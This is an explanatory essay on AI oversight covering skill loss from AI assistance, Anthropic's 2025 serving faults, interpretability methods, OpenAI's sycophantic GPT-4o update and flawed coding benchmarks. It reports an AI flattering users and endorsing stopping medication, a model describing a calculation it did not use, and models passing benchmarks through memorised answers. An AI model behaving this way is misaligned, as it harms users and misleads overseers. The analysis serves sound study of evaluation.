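The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors may have missed mostly small adenomas, which the Norwegian study didn't count, and the two studies' ranges of uncertainty overlap. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it, but it covered only six doctors. The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill therefore justifies more research but only weakly supports Bainbridge.

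### Learning to program with an assistant

Experiments on beginners are better because researchers can decide at random who gets help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years, so they were beginners only at Trio.

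According to InfoQ (2026), the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The group with AI finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could have been chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while people with AI had run into one. This is close to what Bainbridge feared, since finding errors is the skill that someone supervising an AI that writes code would need most.

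Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
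| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, and the researchers paid everyone a fixed fee and told them to work as fast as possible. Someone who expected to use Trio for the next two years would have had more reason to understand it. The assistant used GPT-4o, which was already an old model when the paper appeared. Shen and Tamkin point out that newer systems that do the whole task themselves would give the user even less practice.

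Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI helps or harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment with 211 people, those given an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the rest when working without it. That would move an average student up to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. A group of trials with 1,222 people found a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations, which would move the same student down to about the 34th percentile. In Fan and colleagues' experiment with 117 people, those who had ChatGPT's help wrote better essays than those who didn't, but there was no detectable difference in how much they learned.

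In both the trial that found a gain and the larger set that found a loss, people who asked for explanations or hints generally did better than those who asked for finished text or solutions. Again, people mostly chose what to ask for, so randomly assigning them to an assistant that gives only hints or one that gives answers would be more convincing than another comparison of AI with no AI.

Such effects are even harder to see outside experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that groups training for an elite skill practised in different styles. The differences are consistent with AI use, but the paper's tests do not show that AI caused them. Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of their experiment. In an early trial, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway.

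### Skills worth losing

People have often been right to let a skill go, because keeping it up would have taken time from a more useful one. Nobody now trains sixty people to add and subtract, as was done for Prony's tables, and most programmers can't write the processor instructions that their compilers produce. On this view, a decline in what people can do unaided is no worse than a driver's inability to mend a carburettor, as long as the aid is available when needed.

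The colonoscopy figures allow a rough test of this. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raises detection 8.1 points above the old level when it is on, and doctors do 6 points worse than before when it is off, a clinic would need to use AI in more than about 43 percent of examinations to find adenomas in more patients than before. But doctors in the trials' comparison groups may already have become worse at working without AI, as the Polish researchers suggest. The real gain over the old level could then be as little as 2.1 points, and the clinic would need to use AI in more than about 74 percent of examinations. In either case, a clinic that always used AI would do better than before as long as the AI kept working.

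Dropping a skill is safest when failures are rare, people notice them, and somebody else can still do the work. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites did the job far more accurately. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or attack the satellite system. Officers didn't need to be as good at it as their predecessors, but the Navy no longer wanted a fleet in which hardly anyone could do it.

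The economist Gary Becker argued in 1964 that employers are reluctant to pay to teach general skills, because employees can take them to a competitor. Trainees usually pay instead, by accepting low wages while they do routine work. If AI can do that work more cheaply, trainees have less to offer in return for training, and every employer would prefer to hire specialists trained elsewhere. Airlines have the same incentive, but regulators require their pilots to practise emergencies in simulators and pass regular checks, so no airline can save money by leaving the training to its rivals.

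## What lies beneath the interface of an AI system

Pilots can practise emergencies in a simulator because engineers designed the aircraft and know roughly what it does when a part fails. Engineers have similar knowledge of part of an AI system, because people wrote the software that handles a user's message and designed the chips it runs on. But the answer comes from a neural network, and nobody designed the steps the network takes to produce it. Engineers chose the network's size and layout and wrote a procedure for training it, and the training set the *weights*, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output.

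A bad answer can come from the designed layer or the learned one, and the user usually can't tell which. Specialists can repair the designed layer much as they would any other software, but to repair the learned layer, which consists of the network's weights, they first have to discover what the network is doing.

### Three faults in the software around Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user reports. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough that the company investigated and found three separate faults, all in the designed layer.

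Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its neural network calculates a probability for each possible next token, and ordinary software picks one at random from the more likely ones. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality of answers on each.

From 5 August, a routing fault sent some messages for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company shared work between servers made the fault much more frequent, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had repeated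 trouble while others noticed nothing.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on the servers with Google's chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that should hardly ever appear. Someone who asked a question in English might get an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle, or code with an obvious syntax error. At about the same time, new code exposed a fault in the compiler for those chips that could make the software drop the most probable token.

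Anthropic's tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also produced different symptoms on different machines, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change made that day.

A rough calculation shows how a test could miss the routing fault. Suppose a model normally gets 80 percent of 1,000 test questions right, but only 40 percent of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of questions are misrouted, the expected score falls to 79.7 percent, but chance often moves the score by more than a point. If 16 percent are misrouted, the expected score falls to 73.6 percent. That drop is easy to see, but only if the test questions pass through the same servers as users' messages. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run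 tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

Microsoft's crash reports are much easier to collect than reports of faults in a language model, because a program that crashes has plainly failed. A language model that is working properly still gives some poor answers, so one poor answer is hardly evidence of a fault. Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand. That may well be true, but users cannot check it, because an answer weakened on purpose would look the same as one weakened by accident.

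### Tracing the compiler fault

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software for Google's chips occasionally dropped the most probable token, even when set to always choose it. They added a workaround and later found the cause. The program calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to a more precise 32-bit format to save time. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable.

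A simplified example shows how a token could disappear. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4004. The 16-bit format can't store this number exactly, for the same reason that computers can't store 0.1 exactly, so it stores 0.400390625 instead. If another step calculates the highest probability in 32 bits and keeps only tokens that reach 0.4004, it rejects the most likely token.

In late August the engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the program found the most probable tokens with an approximate method that was supposed to be inexact only about unlikely ones. With certain settings and certain numbers of requests processed together, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

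The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. They eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the fault on Google's chips but gave correct results on an ordinary processor, and sent it to the engineers who had developed the approximate method. Anthropic also changed to an exact method, which by then was not much slower. Users' reports led the company to find the same fault in another model, Opus 3, and it added this to its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September.

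Like Nicely with his Pentium, the engineers found one real fault while tracking down another. They could recognise both because they knew what the software was supposed to do. A list of the most probable tokens should contain the ones with the highest probabilities, and any other processor can check it. Nobody has a similar description of what the weights are supposed to do at each step.

### Three kinds of transparency

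In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that a specialist may have about a program. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries it out. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Someone can have any one of these without the others. They apply to Claude roughly as follows.

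| Kind of transparency | Software around the model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Functional (which algorithm) | Engineers chose the algorithms | Mostly missing |
| Structural (how the code carries it out) | Engineers can read the code, but compilers hide some of what happens | Engineers know the arithmetic, but mostly not what each part contributes |
| Run (what happened on one occasion) | Engineers had to reconstruct it | Engineers can in principle record every number |

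Creel's examples show why it helps to distinguish these kinds of transparency. Cosmic rays can corrupt data in a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the program won't reveal this, because the program is correct. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that nobody else in their field had noticed, although everyone knew which calculation the packages were supposed to do.

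Machine learning involves two algorithms, one that engineers write to train the network and one that the network ends up with. Creel says that in a small enough network, someone with the weights and an input could follow every neuron (the network's basic unit) and predict the result. They still wouldn't know why the network got the answer right, or how much each neuron contributed.

Humphreys blamed such opacity partly on the speed of computers. Creel instead blames the length of programs, since checking every step of a long one could take more than a lifetime.

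Programmers normally start with an algorithm, write code to carry it out and then run the code. Specialists who study a trained network start with the runs, which they can record in full, and have to find an algorithm that describes them. They may not find a short one, because some of what a network does may have no simpler description than the network itself.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*Interpretability* research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. This makes individual neurons a poor starting point.

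*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a "replacement model", described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, to imitate parts of the original using components that are easier to interpret. It has 30 million of these components, called features, and only a few are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they can then draw a graph of how features influenced one another and the answer, remove the parts that matter least, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

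To study addition, researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature for "the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9" appears as a regular grid of 100 points, and one for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produces "the sum is near 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and produces "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

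Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but the graph shows no such steps. In case the model had used a different method in this conversation, the researchers also traced how it produced 95 there, and found the same features.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by estimating the sum and separately working out the last digit, but when asked how it got the answer, it describes carrying the one. The paper attributes this mismatch to how the model learned each skill. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. Nothing in this process required the explanation to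 match the method. A user who asks a model how it reached an answer may therefore get a correct method that the model did not use, and could easily mistake that fluent answer for a record of the calculation. People also give poor accounts of how they do things.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no obvious sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, so the feature evidently took part in the calculation. The researchers did not explain how the model recognises that a journal reference calls for addition.

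### Changing a program's language but not its purpose

The same calculation can be written in many programming languages. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) asked whether models represent what a program does separately from the language it is written in.

In one experiment, 26 models read descriptions of 310 programming tasks, each followed by some standard text. The models then had to write the programs without access to the descriptions. The best models still wrote many correct programs, so their internal state at the standard text must have contained much of the information they needed.

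The researchers then tried to edit that state. Suppose it is roughly a sum of separate contributions:

state ≈ common part + function + language + strategy

Here "function" is what the program computes, and "strategy" is whether it uses a loop or calls itself. If this is right, subtracting the state for "sum the digits, in Java" from the state for "multiply the digits, in Java" leaves only the difference between the functions. Adding that difference to the state for "sum the digits, in Python" should make the model write a Python program that multiplies the digits.

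Edits of this kind generally worked in three leading open models and in a fourth with a different design, even when the researchers calculated them only from other languages. The researchers could also take a prompt that specified neither function nor language, add one edit for each, and get the program they wanted. Changing function, language and strategy together was much harder. The edits did not work in Pythia, an older model with little training on code.

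Parnas divided his index program so that a programmer could change one decision without changing the others. Training seems to have produced a similar, though imperfect, separation in these models without anyone asking for it. An edit for strategy derived from the language Haskell also made a model write Java in a style more typical of Haskell.

The test was also narrow. It used four tasks that the models could already do without looking back, and the prompts that supplied the edits had the same wording as those that received them. In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues showed models an example program and checked whether they had stored an exact copy. One model reproduced the example in 39 of 40 attempts when it could look back. When it couldn't, it never reproduced the example, but 31 of its 40 programs still worked, which suggests it had kept something more abstract than the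 text. But the model with the different design reproduced the example in 35 of 40 attempts from its stored state alone, so it may have memorized the text.

Two small networks trained on artificial data with a similar structure predicted that data almost equally well. Combined edits worked in 99 percent of trials in one network and 9 percent in the other. The second network may have kept the information somewhere else, but the result shows that two networks with similar performance can differ internally.

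### Testing an explanation by changing the inside

An explanation of a network can predict all its answers and still be wrong about how it reaches them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a small example. Given four digits, each 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers are the same. The final answer is yes for 0, 0, 1, 1, because both pairs match, and no for 0, 0, 0, 1, because only one pair does.

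One possible algorithm follows this description exactly. Another counts the 1s and answers yes if the count is even. Both give the same answer for all sixteen possible inputs, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at the answers.

Geiger and his colleagues describe a network for this task with four inputs, two layers of four neurons and an output. Two neurons in the first layer calculate

max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁),

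where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the first two digits. These are equal only if the digits match. The other two neurons in that layer do the same for the last pair. The network can't be counting 1s, because the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set all four neurons to 0, although one contains no 1s and the other contains two.

To test the matching algorithm, a researcher can run the network on 0, 0, 0, 0 but set the first two neurons to the values they would have for 1, 0, 0, 0. According to the algorithm, the network should now proceed as if the first pair differed and the last pair matched, and answer no. It does. If every such change has the effect that the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In symbols,

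τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(ᵢ)).

*L* is the network, *H* is the proposed algorithm, and *i* is a change to the network. The map τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms, and ω translates the change. This condition extends the usual one for an abstraction to cover what happens after someone changes the network.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the same idea to Claude. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Their graph suggested that it first identified the state as Texas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento. If Claude had only memorised an association between "Dallas" and "Austin", there would have been no intermediate step to change, though the graph suggested that it also used a shortcut of that kind.

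### The objection that any explanation would pass

In a real network, researchers rarely find a variable such as "the first pair matches" isolated in two neurons. They therefore train an *alignment map*, which converts the neurons' activity into new coordinates, some of which are meant to represent only that variable. They change those coordinates and convert the result back into neural activity. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

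*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the test for causal abstraction means very little without a limit on how complicated the map between network and algorithm can be. Under the paper's assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that does the task. The most important assumption is that every input produces a different pattern of activity in each layer. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from the pattern and assign whatever value the algorithm needs. The match comes from the map, so it isn't evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

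They also tested this in practice, on tasks including a version of the matching problem with groups of four numbers instead of single digits. With linear maps, the matching algorithm fitted the first layer of a small trained network well and the third layer much less well, which seemed to show where in the network the computation happened. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated a location. It even fitted a network with random weights in more than 80 percent of tests.

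Another task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a complicated map, Sutter and colleagues found a perfect match between an algorithm for this task and untrained language models. Those models could not do the task at all, so the match must have come from the map.

An early theory in philosophy held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states. Critics objected that a loose enough mapping makes this condition trivial to meet. Geiger and his colleagues agree that loose mapping rules would allow too many claims about what a system represents. They suggest approaching the question through generalisation and prediction, so that an explanation must correctly predict what the network will do in new cases.

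Sutter and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own theorem. It proves that a suitable map exists, but the map may fit the known inputs without working on others, and it may be impossible to learn from limited data. For one algorithm for the matching problem, their maps stayed at about 50 percent accuracy, which they suspect was because the map was too small. However, the maps for random networks were accurate even on examples kept out of the training data, so requiring maps to generalise does not fully solve the problem. A useful test would need examples that differ more from those used to find the map.

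Another reply is to allow only simple maps. This depends on the network storing information in a simple way, and there is growing evidence that networks store some of it in other ways. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can mislead by combining causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable researchers hoped to find. More flexible maps made this more likely, and one made it appear that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if a network and an algorithm agree after every change, this may not show where in the network each variable is.

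The most practical safeguard is to try the same method on a network that can't be using the algorithm, much as Eklund's group looked for differences in brain scans that contained none. If a map finds the algorithm in an untrained network as easily as in a trained one, the result isn't evidence of what training produced. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became more accurate as training progressed, so this comparison can still be informative.

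By this standard, the experiments on programming hold up fairly well. The edits only added a fixed difference, worked in languages that weren't used to calculate them, and failed in Pythia. The objection also applies less to Lindsey and colleagues, because they didn't train a map to find an algorithm they already had in mind, and they labelled and grouped features before testing the effects of changing them. However, their replacement model may work differently from the original. They regard a change in the original model's answer as the best evidence that the two work the same way, at least for the part they are testing.

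### How much of a model is explained

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate dates from March 2025 and covers one small model, so it is a poor guide to larger models released since. It also counts prompts rather than how much of the model's work the researchers understood, and they wrote that even in the successful cases they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

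Some of the gaps come from the method. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the graphs represent the difference as errors that nobody can interpret. One major part of the network moves information between words, and the method also doesn't explain what determines which information it moves.

In the medical examples, the researchers could explain some of the model's answers better than others. Given a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under her ribs, the model suggested asking about problems with her vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the description never named it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about her appetite, which would fit a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. In another case, the model sensibly suggested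 asking a man with swollen ankles about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether it was weighing one diagnosis against another. A doctor reading only the two answers would have had no reason to think that the researchers understood one better than the other.

The work is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method succeeds, a trained person usually needs an hour or two to get the general picture, and checking it can take longer. Anthropic has millions of users, but at that rate someone working 2,000 hours a year could study only 1,000 to 2,000 prompts, even if every one gave a clear result.

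Researchers can still learn from a few prompts. When they studied how the model added 36 and 59, they found features that it also used in many other places. But a hidden fault may affect only prompts that nobody has studied, or lie in the part of the computation that the graphs leave out. The researchers wrote that if their methods found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence that it was safe.

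## Who checks AI systems on behalf of their users

Interpretability researchers can explain only a small part of what happens inside a language model, so specialists mostly check a model by its behaviour. They give it test questions, talk to it and watch how people use it. OpenAI did all of this before releasing a ChatGPT update in April 2025, but had to withdraw it within days because it flattered users.

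### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

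An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.72. If it counts for only 70 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.71, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

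The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics and coding. The company then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. Users in the test preferred the update's answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

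People who tested the update by hand were less happy with it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that staff set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy before release. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company released the update because of the good numbers. None of OpenAI's release checks measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

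OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes more harmful endorsements, including support for a user who had stopped taking medication. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying."

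The new instructions were only a stopgap. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin pointed out that prompting alone can't remove sycophancy once training has put it in a model's weights. Intel could correct five entries in a table, but OpenAI's engineers had no list of faulty weights, so they replaced all the weights with an older set. This is quick and doesn't require anyone to understand the fault, but the result is only as good as the older version.

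The older version that OpenAI restored, a release from late March, had some of the same fault. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that the company didn't want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other executives had already received puzzling emails from people who thought that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud, not searching conversations for signs of distress. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, arrived in August. By November the reporters had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, though nobody can tell from such cases how much the flattery contributed.

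After August, OpenAI studied a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, but only about seven people in an A/B test of 10,000. Some of those seven would have been ill without the update being tested, so a test of that size could hardly have detected whether the update was making things worse.

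The test was also biased towards flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but advice is often a credence good, so they may never learn whether it was sound. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good.

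### What a benchmark score leaves out

Outsiders who want to compare models often rely on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark score reduces hundreds of attempts to one number and doesn't show how each was marked. In 2026 specialists examined several well-known benchmarks and found that many of the tasks were faulty.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from 12 open-source projects. An AI model reads a description of each problem and writes a fix, and software then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI created this set in 2024 by paying engineers to remove bad problems from an earlier version. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They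 found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these. In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The 82 faulty problems are about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems, not 59.4 percent as The Decoder reported. If nobody could honestly pass those 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent. The best model had reached 80.9 percent, so there was little room left to tell good models apart.

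OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included information from training about roughly when the setting had been introduced. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of the original corrections. Faulty tests lower a score and answers from training raise it, so a score could look plausible despite both errors.

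OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Others were relying on it too, including the Center for AI Safety, whose *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the centre's public dashboard would track it. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a contributor to the forum LessWrong published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to write. One set wrongly required a function called "is not one of" to return false for a value that wasn't on the list. A commenter who had audited the whole set of tasks judged 15 to 24 percent of them unsolvable, and had told the maintainers but got no reply.

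In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4 percent of the whole set), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

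The best models had by then passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, or about 587. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, at most 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

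A benchmark's makers can keep its answers secret to stop models from learning them, but then outsiders can't check the answers. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that by 12 June the organisation had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. A model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong answer key would have lost a point.

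### How a better model could get a worse score

Faults can also arise when evaluators turn sound results into a headline figure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

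*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the values of *h* and β that best fit a model's successes and failures on about 230 tasks.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software also penalized large values of β, which METR considered a mistake. The penalty made every curve too flat, and for the strongest models a flatter curve crossed 50 percent at a longer task length. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

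METR also checked how much its other choices mattered. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its performance. In the original data, the model sometimes failed very easy tasks, which flattened the curve, and there were no tasks over 30 hours to lower its far end, so the estimated horizon was longer. Leaving out tasks that were already public cut the same model's horizon by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a handful of tasks it had done particularly well on.

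The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR's published margin of error is often a factor of two in either direction, so the March correction was smaller than the uncertainty METR had already reported. A buyer who saw only "12 hours" could make a much bigger mistake by assuming the model could be left to work alone for that long. One of the method's main developers at METR (2026) has warned against this reading. Opus 4.6's horizon was only a little over an hour on the stricter standard of succeeding 80 percent of the time.

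### Who can see what

Different people could find these faults because they had access to different things. Access to a leading commercial model is usually divided roughly as follows, though agreements between companies and evaluators vary.

| Who is checking | What they can usually examine | What is usually closed to them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | The weights, the training data, unreleased versions and, within privacy rules, records of use | The inside of competitors' models |
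| Government institutes | Some models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Training data and most users' conversations |
| Outside evaluators | Released models, some early versions and their own private tests | Training data, unless the developer answers questions about it |
| Academics | Released models, and the weights of open ones | The weights of closed models |
| The public | Answers, companies' reports and public benchmarks | Private tests and internal warnings |

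Outside evaluators face limits even when a company cooperates. When METR saw how well Opus 4.6 had done on the public tasks, it asked Anthropic whether the model had trained on them. Anthropic said no, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, but METR couldn't search the training data. A company can also have special access to the test. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

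Openness about methods can partly make up for this. Anyone could read the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so a forum contributor was able to find many of the faults about five months before OpenAI published its audit. An outsider also fitted a different kind of curve to METR's data. But outsiders could not have learned in advance from public material that OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the April update.

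### Five ways to widen access

The most ambitious proposal is in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An evaluator inside OpenAI in April 2025 could have tried the update before users did and asked the testers what bothered them.

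Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An annual auditor could easily have missed an update that lasted only a few days, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. But the auditor could have noticed that the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and asked whether testers who objected could delay a release. California's register of auditors helps people find someone qualified to do the work, but being on the register doesn't by itself give an auditor anything to inspect.

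The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access that may include the source code. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are better suited to investigating a lasting problem than to checking an update due in a week.

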